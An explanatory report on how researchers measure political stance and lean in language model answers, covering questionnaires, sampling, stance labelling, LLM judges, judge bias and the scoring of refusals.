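# Measuring political stance in language model outputs, and whether short responses represent longer ones

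## What is measured when a model is said to lean left or right?

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Chatbots run on these models and answer questions about taxes, immigration or elections. Since the early 2020s, researchers, newspapers and the companies that build the models have tried to find out whether those answers favour one side of politics. They ask a model political questions, score its replies and place the result on a scale. Most of these tests put chatbots left of centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave a popular online questionnaire to 26 models, and nearly all landed in its left-libertarian quarter.

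However, the result depends on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave eight leading models two Swiss tests, a questionnaire of policy questions written for voters and a set of 48 real referenda on which the models had to vote yes or no. The models' questionnaire answers generally matched left-wing parties best, but most models' referendum votes matched centre and centre-right parties best. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes. Replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no explains some of the fall in agreement, but Barmettler argues that it does not explain the change in direction.

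### Why one question has many answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that, this time with the prompt and the first token both in view. The loop runs until the model produces a special token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a limit. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of that exact answer is a product:

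P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks whether cities should adopt rent control, and the model gives probability 0.7 to "Rent" as the first token, 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". About one run in five will open with "Yes", and because each token depends on the earlier ones, those runs will probably argue for rent control. A run that opens with "Rent" may turn into a neutral explanation. The model therefore has a distribution of answers to the question, and a researcher who asks once sees a single sample from it.

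A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software takes the most probable token at every step, so in this example every answer opens with "Rent". The model still gave "Yes" a fifth of the probability, so the repetition makes its answer look firmer than it is.

Wording adds a second spread, since a new prompt means a new x and a new distribution. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate the two with a standard identity from statistics. If C is a model's political score and s is one way of putting the questions, then

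Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the average spread of the model's answers when the prompt stays fixed. The second is the spread of its average score across prompts, estimated from 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and similar features.

Few studies both repeat each prompt many times and vary the prompts widely. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each questionnaire ten times per model at temperature 0.7, and tried ten wordings on seven of the models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied six models before the Swedish election. They put every issue into 77 writing tasks and sent each prompt once at temperature zero, so their results measure variation across tasks but not across repeated runs.

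### Stance, lean and refusal

Here is an invented answer to the rent-control question:

> Rent control limits how much a landlord can raise the rent each year. Supporters point out that it keeps long-standing tenants in their homes, shields pensioners from sudden increases and lets children stay at the same school, and in a city where rents have outrun wages it can bring relief within months. Critics say it may discourage new building. Cities have to weigh these concerns.

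A text's stance is the position it takes for or against a stated proposition or policy. The answer's explicit stance is neutral because it recommends nothing. But it gives supporters four benefits in 39 words and critics one objection in seven words. Supporters also "point out" the benefits, while critics only "say" their objection, and a "may" softens it. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models write about international conflicts, calls this kind of pattern argument bias, which it defines as an imbalance in the strength, quantity and depth of the arguments for each side.

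One such answer is weak evidence about the model that wrote it. A lean is a consistent tilt to one political side across many answers, whether or not any of them states a position. If the same model also gave the left more space in answers about schools, policing and energy, it would have a lean without having taken a stance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It separates "personal political expression", where the model presents a political opinion as its own, from "asymmetric coverage", where the model emphasizes one legitimate viewpoint or omits others although the user did not want a one-sided account. It also lists political refusals. A model refuses when it declines to answer or to take a position, and OpenAI counts this as bias only when its own rules for the model give no valid reason to decline.

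Lean can also mean the slant that readers perceive. Andrew Hall of Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors had users judge models' answers, and the users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Because this method measures perception, a reader who already favours rent control might well miss the imbalance in the answer above.

### The questionnaires

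The most common instrument is the Political Compass Test (PCT), a website that dates from 2000. It presents 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A formula converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one on an economic axis from left to right and the other on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI still gives the test to chatbots and charts the results, although researchers have found faults in the test's scoring.

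The test is popular, but Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object in *Only a Little to the Left* that its makers have published little about how they wrote the propositions or whom they tried them out on. They also object that some propositions have nothing to do with politics, such as one on whether astrology explains things accurately. They compare the test with the political items of the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

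Other researchers use voting-advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters to parties before an election. Politicians have positions on the same questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs. Barmettler used Smartvote, which has 75 questions, and compared the models with 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 propositions from three Swedish applications and added ten of their own. OpenAI instead wrote about 500 questions of its own on 100 topics, with each topic in five versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative.

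### From question to score

Every test follows the same steps, whatever the instrument. The researcher picks a question, puts it in a prompt, collects a response, labels the response and combines the labels into a score. An error can enter at any step, and a reader cannot tell from the score which step it was.

A model's measured leaning can depend on which questions it is asked. Faulborn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two statements about government assistance. The model agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed that government should take more responsibility for seeing that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. A questionnaire with only one of these statements would have shown the model leaning right or left on economics depending on which one it included.

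The wording of the prompt can also shift the result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared slanted versions of survey questions with the originals. Averaged over nine models, wording that favoured one side of an issue moved the measured stance 0.74 points towards that side, while wording that favoured the opposite side moved it only 0.23 points the other way. Prompts described as neutral may also favour one side. In the Swedish study, the neutral form of one task, in the paper's English translation, is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which seems hard to do while arguing against adoption. No model wrote mostly opposing answers on any of the 107 neutrally framed propositions, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the wording and choice of propositions may be part of the reason.

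Models may also return blank answers or refuse to respond, and a study that drops these cases measures only the lean of the remaining answers. DeepSeek's model returned 1,720 blank answers in that study, and for all but one the provider recorded length as the reason for stopping. The model may have used up its allowance on hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the Swiss referendum questions in the main condition, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

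A stance label also depends on the judgement of the person or model that assigns it. The scheme of Bruinsma and colleagues has five stance labels, from "only pro" to "only con", and a sixth for refusals. One coder might label the rent-control answer "neutral/ambivalent" because it mentions both sides, while another might choose "mostly pro" because of the space it gives to one. Agreement between two labellers is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Two researchers on Faulborn's team reached 0.68 when they labelled the stance of 264 model answers. Machine graders also differ from one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed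 when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had requested.

The last step is to average the labels, which hides how the answers were distributed. Bruinsma and colleagues turn their five labels into +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, leave out refusals and take the mean. On the proposition that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 answers that were only pro, one mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times. The score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.459. Half of the 74 answers opposed the proposal and a third were neutral, but the score alone suggests mild opposition. A score of zero is even more ambiguous, because it could come from 74 neutral answers or from 37 wholly in favour and 37 wholly against. Treating missing answers as neutral can also push a score toward the middle. Barmettler gave unreadable questionnaire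 replies the neutral midpoint, then checked that other values did not change the main finding.

Someone has to assign a political side to each proposition before the scores can be combined into a lean, because a positive score could mean agreement with raising taxes or with cutting them. Scales also differ between studies. OpenAI's runs from 0 to 1 and measures how biased an answer is, whichever side it favours.

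The psychological terms reliability and validity help to separate these failures. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is said to measure. A test needs both, because a model could get the same score on the PCT's social axis every time without that score measuring authority. In Sakhawat and colleagues' data, models' scores on this axis had almost no correlation with their scores on another test's authority scale (0.03), but a strong one with their scores on that test's cultural progressivism scale (0.72).

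### Four kinds of short answer

Much of this research rests on very short responses, which researchers obtain in several ways. One method uses first-token probabilities and doesn't require the model to write anything. Debevc and colleagues end the prompt with the permitted answer keys, such as A to D, and record the probability of each key as the next token. They then rescale the four probabilities to add up to one, which discards whatever probability the model gave to all other tokens. The result is a full distribution over the options, obtained without random sampling.

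In a forced-choice test, the model produces text by picking one of the listed options, and the researcher records its choice. Barmettler's instructions allowed only one of four replies to each item on the questionnaire, ranging from yes to no, with no elaboration. Debevc and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the model first writes a free answer and then matches it to an option. The scores from the two methods differed. Each token depends on those before it, so a choice made after a paragraph of reasoning comes from a different distribution than a choice made immediately.

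The other two kinds are ordinary prose, and they are easy to confuse because both may be 30 words long. A length-capped answer is one that the model is instructed to keep within a given length. For the Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, told each model to write no more than 30 words and asked each question five times. A truncated answer is one that the software cuts off at a token limit the model isn't told about. Bruinsma and colleagues set this limit at about 1,024 tokens and kept the answers that reached it if they contained any text. Providers usually record whether an answer was cut off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists separate codes for a response that ended naturally, one that hit the token limit and one that the model declined to give.

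In the product formula, a hidden limit of k tokens leaves the prompt x unchanged, so the first k factors are the same as for the full answer. Anyone with the complete answer can therefore produce any truncated version by deleting the end. An instruction to be brief becomes part of x and may change every factor, so cutting the long answer will not produce the one the model would have written under the instruction. The instruction can have a large effect. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* replicated the Post's test and found that removing the 30-word instruction lowered the share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments from about 80% to 62%.

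Cutting a response short can change its label even though the remaining words are unchanged. If a limit hidden from the model had cut off the rent-control answer after "within months", a coder would see arguments for only one side. If the model had instead been told to use ten words, it might have written that rent control protects tenants but can discourage new building.

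## How is a written answer turned into a stance score?

Studies that let models write freely often produce more text than people can read. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 148,302 answers in Swedish, using a method adapted from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). *IssueBench* sent 636,000 writing requests to each of eight models and sampled five answers per request, for a total of about 25 million texts. A program has to label this many answers, and researchers usually check its labels against a few hundred answers they have labeled by hand.

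### Rules that look for a keyword

The simplest program searches for words. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used one on answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. The prompts told the model to choose between two labels, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "favorable" and "detrimental". When the model wrote more than the label, the program took the first label as the answer. If the label was negated, as in "not favorable", the program recorded the opposite stance. The researchers discarded unclear answers and inspected samples by hand to see whether the rules covered the models' phrasings.

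This works as long as the model keeps to the format. Suppose the proposition is that cities should adopt rent control, and the model writes: "I agree that many people disagree with rent control, and I think they are right." The first label is "agree" and nothing negates it, so the program records support from an answer that opposes the policy. It makes the opposite error with "It is hard to disagree with rent control", recording opposition because the sentence negates "disagree" without using the word "not". An answer that opens with "Whether you agree or disagree depends on your values" counts as support only because "agree" comes first. If models tend to repeat the options in the order of the prompt, this error will favour whichever option the researcher listed first. Ceron and colleagues ran every prompt again with the labels swapped, mainly to test the models, but the swap would also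 reveal this coding error.

Discarding unclear answers can skew a result too. In one condition of *Framing the Narrative*, which built the Poli-Shift dataset, the prompt describes the user and demands a rating on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often wrote an overview of the issue instead of giving a rating. After up to five retries, 47% of the prompts with a conservative user still had no usable rating, compared with 37% of those with a liberal user. The researchers left the model out of that analysis.

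### Sentiment as a stand-in for stance

Sentiment analysis measures whether the tone of a text is positive or negative. The oldest versions count words from a list of pleasant and unpleasant terms, and newer ones use a trained model. A researcher who uses sentiment as a stand-in for stance treats a positive text as support and a negative text as opposition.

Here is an invented answer about rent control:

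> Rents in this city are cruel. Families are losing their homes while landlords exploit the shortage. The council must cap rents now.

A word list would find four negative terms ("cruel", "losing", "exploit" and "shortage") and no positive ones, so the answer would be scored as strongly opposed to a policy it supports. A word list could also give the wrong score to a cheerful answer. If a model wrote that the city is thriving, that tenants have more choice than ever and that the council should leave this success alone, the tone would be positive but the stance would be against a cap. In both cases the tone is about the housing market, while the stance is about a proposal to change it. *Stay Tuned* (2025), a paper on using language models for sentiment analysis and stance detection, cites earlier research showing that stance towards a subject is often distinct from the text's overall sentiment.

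Measuring tone towards a named target, instead of the tone of the whole text, removes part of the problem, but only if the target is the proposal itself. If the target were "the rental market", harsh words about landlords would still distort the score.

### Classifiers trained on labelled answers

A stance classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can use the whole sentence where a rule uses one word. Faulborn and colleagues began with a ready-made classifier that an earlier team had used on answers to the Political Compass Test. It uses BART-Large, a language model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. Given an answer and a set of candidate labels, it estimates how well each label follows from the answer, and it needs no political training examples to do this.

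Its labels also matched the team's own labels for 264 answers too poorly to be usable. The team then trained it on 1,320 further answers, which one team member had labelled "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "unrelated". The retrained version reached a macro F1 of 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of a label's assignments that are correct, with recall, the proportion of answers that should receive a label that actually do. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, with each label weighted equally.

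The team kept a label only if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9, which removed about a third of the final data. The same filter applies to the test, where the results by label cover 182 of the 264 hand-labelled answers, so the 0.93 figure describes only answers that the classifier labelled with high confidence. If the discarded answers were mostly hedged, the remaining data would make the models seem to take clear stances more often than they do.

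Even among the easy answers, the classifier found too little agreement and too much disagreement. In the hand labels, 55 of the 182 answers agreed with the statement, 39 disagreed, 46 were neutral and 42 were unrelated. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier marked about 51 as agreeing, 44 as disagreeing and 41 as neutral. The net score is agreement minus disagreement, divided by the number of related answers. It falls from 16/140, or 0.11, with the hand labels to 7/136, or 0.05, with the classifier's labels. The counts for agreement and disagreement are each off by only four or five answers, but the net score is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a few errors in one direction can halve it.

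The classifier also had trouble with replies that contained only a number from 1 to 5. Its confidence on these was usually in the 0.8s, below the cut-off, so the team went back to a rule that counted 1 and 2 as "disagree", 3 as "neutral", and 4 and 5 as "agree".

### LLM judges and the IssueBench scale

Small classifiers do not always work well on new kinds of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tried several on news articles and web pages, found that none did well, and used larger models instead. An LLM judge is a language model that labels another model's output using criteria written in its prompt. A researcher can change the criteria by editing the prompt, without training anything.

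To build the stance classifier for IssueBench, two researchers labelled 500 answers from a pilot study. They disagreed on only 14, which a third researcher settled. With these label proportions, chance would give about 19% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.97. That is unusually high for political text, but nearly half of the answers were entirely one-sided, which makes them easier to label, and both annotators belonged to the team that designed the study. Röttger and colleagues then tested 13 models with eight versions of a judging prompt and chose the best combination, which used Llama-3.1 70B.

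The scale is the one that the Swedish study later adopted. The examples below are invented.

| Label | What the text does | Example on rent control |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Presents only the positive side | "Rent control keeps families in their homes." |
| 2, mostly pro | Overwhelmingly positive, with a small mention of the negative | "Rent control keeps families in their homes and children in their schools, though it may slow some building." |
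| 3, neutral/ambivalent | Takes neither side | "Rent control protects current tenants and may reduce building." |
| 4, mostly con | Overwhelmingly negative, with a small mention of the positive | "Rent control shrinks the supply of homes and lets buildings decay, though it helps some tenants." |
| 5, only con | Presents only the negative side | "Rent control shrinks the supply of homes." |
| Refusal | Declines the task | "I can't write about this topic." |

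Suppose a user asks for a short blog post about rent control and receives this:

> Our city should cap rents this year. Nurses and bus drivers now spend half their pay on a flat, and many have moved an hour away from their jobs. A cap would let them stay. It might deter a few developers. Tenants have waited long enough.

The model did the task, so the answer is not a refusal. Four of the five sentences support a cap and one, about developers, gives a drawback, so the label is 2, "mostly pro". Without the sentence about developers, the label would be 1. A judge will also choose 1 if it overlooks that sentence or considers it too minor to count.

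Most of the IssueBench judge's errors were of this kind. Its macro F1 was 0.77 on all the labels and rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly" on each side. It almost never mistook a "pro" text for a "con" text or the reverse. The judge is therefore more reliable for measuring the direction of an answer than its strength.

Stance labels are unclear when the issue they refer to is stated vaguely. IssueBench states many of its issues as bare topics, such as "capitalism", and forms the favourable version by adding "being good". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) objects that this produces positions hardly anyone holds, such as "climate change is good". Chalkidis instead placed each answer between two poles specific to its topic, and also extended the method from writing tasks to requests for information and opinions. Bruinsma and colleagues solved the problem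 by using full policy propositions, so that "pro" always means support for a stated measure.

### From labels to a mean

Researchers usually then average the labels, as the Swedish study did on a scale from +2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con"). Very different sets of answers can have the same average. A mean of +1 could come from a model that always writes "mostly pro" answers, or from one that alternates between "only pro" and "neutral". Similarly, a mean of zero could come from answers that are all neutral or from an even split between "only pro" and "only con". Reporting the standard deviation as well would distinguish these last two cases, since it is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. Averaging also treats the step from "neutral" to "mostly pro" as equal to the step from "mostly pro" to "only pro", though the label definitions don't establish this.

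Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem by counting labels. They said that a model had a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers shared one label. By this rule, GPT-4o-mini had a tendency on 180 of 212 neutrally worded issues, and on 69 of those the tendency was to be neutral. A model that split evenly between strong support and strong opposition would show a tie between two opposite labels, not neutrality. But if 40% of the answers were "only pro" and 40% "mostly pro", no label would reach half, so the rule would find no clear tendency even though four in five answers favoured the issue.

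A score can also depend on whether the denominator includes neutral answers. In their analysis of training data, Ceron and colleagues divided the difference between supporting and opposing documents by the sum of the two. With 20 supporting, 10 opposing and 70 neutral texts, this gives 10/30, or 0.33. Faulborn and colleagues included neutral answers in the denominator, which gives 10/100, or 0.10, for the same texts.

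Faulborn's team then combined two such scores. For right-wing statements and left-wing statements separately, they computed

Net agreement = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

and from these

Bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The result runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. The subtraction cancels some errors. A classifier that reports too much disagreement lowers both terms, and if it lowers them equally, the bias score stays the same. A model that agrees with every statement gets (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so habitual agreement does not count as a political lean. However, that model then gets the same score as one that is neutral throughout. Faulborn and colleagues had two team members independently label the statements as left or right, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77.

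Missing data can also produce a score near zero. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron and colleagues scored models on eight policy areas and kept only statements on which a model's answers stayed the same under rewording and repetition. A score near zero could therefore mean that the model's answers were evenly divided or that too few statements were left. They marked every area with fewer than six reliable statements on average so that readers could tell the two cases apart.

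### How far judges agree with each other and with people

Two judges may score the same written answer differently. *Framing the Narrative* used three models as judges, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, and each scored every answer from one to five. The judges did not know which model had written an answer or which version of the question that model had received. The final score was the median of the three.

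The scorers' agreement depended on which models' answers they were scoring. The study included seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and three closed models, which are available only through their makers.

| Agreement between pairs of judges | Open-weight models' answers | Closed models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Exactly the same score | 55% to 70% | 36% to 48% |
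| Same category (anti, neutral or pro) | 70% to 78% | 40% to 58% |

The correlation between judges' scores can fall because the answers are more alike. If every answer sits near the middle of the scale, small differences between judges have a larger effect on the correlation. That may be part of the reason for the lower correlation on the closed models' answers. But the judges also disagreed more on those answers, since similarity alone would not explain why they gave exactly the same score less often.

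The research team checked the judges against human scores only for open-weight models, the easier group. Three team members scored 200 of these models' answers, spread evenly over ten topics. The median of their scores correlated at 0.85 with the judges' median, and the two medians were within one point of each other on 95% of the answers. They fell in the same category (for, against or neutral) on 80.5%. The annotators agreed with one another about as much as the judges did, with average pairwise correlations of 0.77 and 0.79. One annotator used the middle of the scale more than the other two, perhaps by treating hedged answers as neutral. These figures support using the judges on short answers from open-weight models, but not on answers from closed models, where the judges were least consistent and nobody compared them with people.

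The choice of judge affects some statistics more than others. When *Framing the Narrative* recalculated its main results with one judge at a time, the average effect of slanted wording changed by only 0.09 points, and every effect kept its direction. The share of question pairs in which a change of terms flipped the model to the other side varied much more. For open-weight models, it was 7.8% with Command A as the only judge and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. A flip requires two answers to fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so moving a few borderline answers out of the neutral category can greatly change the number of flips while barely changing the mean.

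### A wrong label may come from the writer or the reader

To check a judge, it would help to know what stance a text was supposed to express. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, arranged this by assigning the stance in advance. They took 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and ran nine models through two steps:

1. The model receives a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and writes an argument of at most 100 words.
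2. The same model, with no record of the first step, receives the proposition and the argument and picks the stance from the same five options.

The team repeated this 100 times for each proposition and stance and put the results in a five-by-five table. If Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the model reads an argument written for stance i as stance j, the diagonal entries are the cases where the stance survived. Their average is the stance preservation rate:

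SPR = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

Perfect preservation scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.2. With the standard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.686, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

Most errors were about the strength of a position. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7% and "disagree" 13.6%, because moderate positions were usually scored as strong ones. When labels only have to match as agree, neutral or disagree, GPT-5.4's rate rises to about 92%, and the nine models range from 68% (GPT-3.5-turbo) to 95% (GPT-4.1). The IssueBench judge also identified the side of an issue much more reliably than the strength of the position.

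The preservation rate cannot show which step caused an error. Suppose a model is told to write an argument for "agree" and the reader labels it "agree strongly". The writer may have overstated the assigned position, so that the label is correct, or the argument may have been moderate and the reader exaggerated it. Two errors can also cancel. If the writer tones down a strong position and the reader then exaggerates the moderate argument, the stance would appear to be perfectly preserved.

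Independent readers can separate the writer's errors from the reader's. Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. When the assigned stance was "agree", the majority of the human readers placed all 20 arguments on the "disagree" side, so the error was in the writing. When the assigned stance was "disagree", the people saw moderate disagreement, but GPT-5.4, labelling the same arguments, consistently chose "disagree strongly", so the error was in the reading. For the neutral arguments, errors occurred at both steps. People thought five of the 20 already took a side, and 13 shifted when GPT-5.4 labelled them.

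Individual human labels matched the human majority 74.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched it 47.2% of the time. Each person's own vote counted towards the majority, which raises the human figure a little, but probably not enough to explain the 27-point gap. The bigger limitation is that the comparison uses only one proposition, which is about AI itself, and a model might behave unusually on that topic.

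A test of political lean should treat an overstated answer differently from a judge's exaggeration. When an answer overstates its argument, users read the stronger position, so a strong label is correct. If the judge exaggerates, the published score makes the model look more opinionated than it is in use.

Simple fixes helped little. With GPT-4o-mini, shuffling the options and averaging five readings left the rate at 0.569, compared with 0.570 before. With GPT-5.4, the researchers prompted the model to check its work in both steps from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer and raised its reasoning effort to medium, which together brought the rate to 0.775. However, the extra reasoning lowered the model's score for preserving neutrality from 0.721 to 0.607, making it a poor choice for a study in which many answers are balanced. The researchers also noticed recurring trouble with negations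 and with propositions containing words like "ban". Models sometimes interpreted cautious support that acknowledged objections to a proposal as opposition to it.

### Whether judges have a lean of their own

Many of the judges come from model families that political tests place left of centre. A judge whose neutral point is left of centre might score a left-leaning answer as balanced. Overall accuracy figures would not reveal this, because they pool the errors on both sides.

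The training-data study partly tests this by comparing labels from two judge models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with human labels on 2,923 news articles. Gemma4-31B broke ties. The judges identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 web documents that humans had labeled left or right, they identified 89% and 81%.

Such a gap can distort a comparison of left and right. People had marked 81 of the web documents as left-leaning and 64 as right-leaning. The precision and recall that Ceron and colleagues report imply that the judges marked about 68 as left and 67 as right, so the difference almost disappeared. Among the news articles, the ratio of left to right fell from 1.8 to about 1.4.

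This could mean that the judges' midpoint lies to the left of the annotators', or that the left-leaning texts in these collections were subtler. A better test would use pairs of answers matched in structure and strength, with one arguing for a policy and the other against it. A judge without a lean should give the two answers scores of equal size and opposite sign. The texts in the training-data study were articles and web pages, and chatbot answers may contain different cues.

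The robustness checks in *Framing the Narrative* do not establish whether the judges place models correctly on the left-right scale. The paper's main results are differences between a model's scores on two slanted versions of a question. If a judge moved every score half a point to the left, both averages would shift equally and the difference would stay the same. Three judges could therefore agree on the effect of wording while all misplacing the models. The three judges were also among the models tested. With Gemma 3 as the only judge, the effect of loaded terms on its own answers was 0.53 points, compared with 0.41 for the median, but the effect of slanted premises was 1.22, compared with 1.55. These results show no consistent sign that Gemma 3 inflated the effects for its own answers, but they also provide little evidence about whether it scored answers too far left or right.

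Human labels are an imperfect standard for testing a judge because annotators can disagree. In the training-data study, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a document supported environmental protection, but only 0.48 on whether it supported restrictive financial policy. Some of a judge's apparent errors on financial policy therefore reflect disagreement among people about the right label.

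Judges may also be less accurate on long answers, which have more room for concessions and changes of direction that judges must weigh to produce one label. The answers in *Framing the Narrative* had at most 50 words, and the arguments in *Stance Drift* had at most 100. *IssueBench* includes requests for texts ranging from song lyrics to essays, but the F1 of 0.77 pools them, so it is unclear whether the essays were harder to code. To test this directly, researchers would need to compare how well judges agree with people on answers of several lengths about the same propositions. Without such a test, a correlation of 0.85 on answers of up to 50 words is weak evidence that the same judges can code a 600-word essay.

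## How is an answer scored when it takes no side?

Chatbots often answer political questions without taking a stance. A chatbot asked whether cities should adopt rent control may decline to give a view, or it may only set out the arguments on both sides. A researcher then has to decide how to score such an answer.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose we ask a model the rent-control question 100 times. It refuses 60 times, argues for rent control 30 times and argues against it 10 times. Each supporting answer counts as one point to the left and each opposing answer as one point to the right.

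| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | (30 − 10) / 40 | 0.50 to the left |
| Count them as neutral | (30 − 10) / 100 | 0.20 to the left |
| Report them as a separate outcome | 60 / 100, and (30 − 10) / 40 | 60% refusals, and 0.50 to the left when the model answers |

The second result is the first multiplied by the response rate (0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20). Counting refusals as neutral therefore makes a model look more neutral the more it refuses. If it refused 80 times and split the other 20 answers 15 to five, its score would fall to 0.10, although the answers people received would be just as one-sided. A model that never refuses and splits its answers 60 to 40 would also score 0.20, although its users would receive more answers, and less one-sided ones.

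The mean without the refusals describes the answers that users get. Reading the 0.50 as the model's underlying view is misleading, because it assumes the 60 missing answers would have split the same way as the other 40. Nobody knows whether they would have. If all 60 had supported rent control, the mean would be 0.80 to the left, and if all 60 had opposed it, the mean would be 0.40 to the right.

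Reporting refusals separately shows both how often a model refuses and which side it takes when it answers, but the result no longer fits on one scale. Refusals also cause problems for other methods, and are one reason a model's first-token probabilities can fail to match the text it goes on to write.

### What a refusal filter removes

Many bias audits remove refusals during data cleaning, before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what this step discards. The paper studies bias against groups of people, not political lean, but a political audit that filters out refusals has the same problem.

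The researchers asked three small open-weight models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to someone or working with them. The person was either American or North Korean and had a current or past mental health condition. A second set of prompts asked what action to take, for instance on housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses. All 154 confirmed refusals across the two sets came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Filtering out refusals would remove this gap from an audit's results.

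Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four LLM judges. None of them identified the gap, and several made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. On one word list, Bias-Lexicon, responses about North Koreans had 2.16 times the average bias score of responses about Americans without the refusals, but only 1.95 times with them. A polite refusal contains almost no biased words, so it gets a low bias score, and the larger number of refusals about North Koreans lowered that group's average. On the other word list, HurtLex, the ratio rose, but only because the list contains the word "can" and the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t".

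A better judge would not solve this, because each instrument scores one response at a time and the unequal treatment only appears when someone compares refusal rates across groups. Refusals are also easy to miscount. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a filter that matched only the straight one missed them, which cut the measured ratio of refusals in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the answers, with a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer anyway. A political audit could do the same for each side's requests, because a score based only on finished campaign speeches will miss that a model writes them for one party and declines to write them for the other.

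### Estimating avoidance before ideology

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built the separation into a statistical model. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and collected 105 open-ended responses to each statement from each of six models. Another language model sorted the responses into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer".

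The first stage estimates whether a model will avoid a statement. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In its standard form, the probability of avoiding statement i is

P(avoid i) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid, βᵢ is the level of θ at which avoiding and answering are equally likely, and αᵢ is how sharply the probability changes around that level. If α is 1 and β is 0, a model with θ = 0 avoids the statement half the time, and one with θ = 2 avoids it 88% of the time. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow negative probabilities.)

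The second stage uses only the responses that agree or disagree, and estimates a separate θ for left-right position. It does not assume that the four options are evenly spaced, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger for one statement than for another.

ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements and Llama 3.2 1B avoided 55.02%. Wachter and colleagues also trained four versions of these models to be liberal or conservative, and those versions avoided between 0.42% and 12.56%. They conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid ideological questions and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

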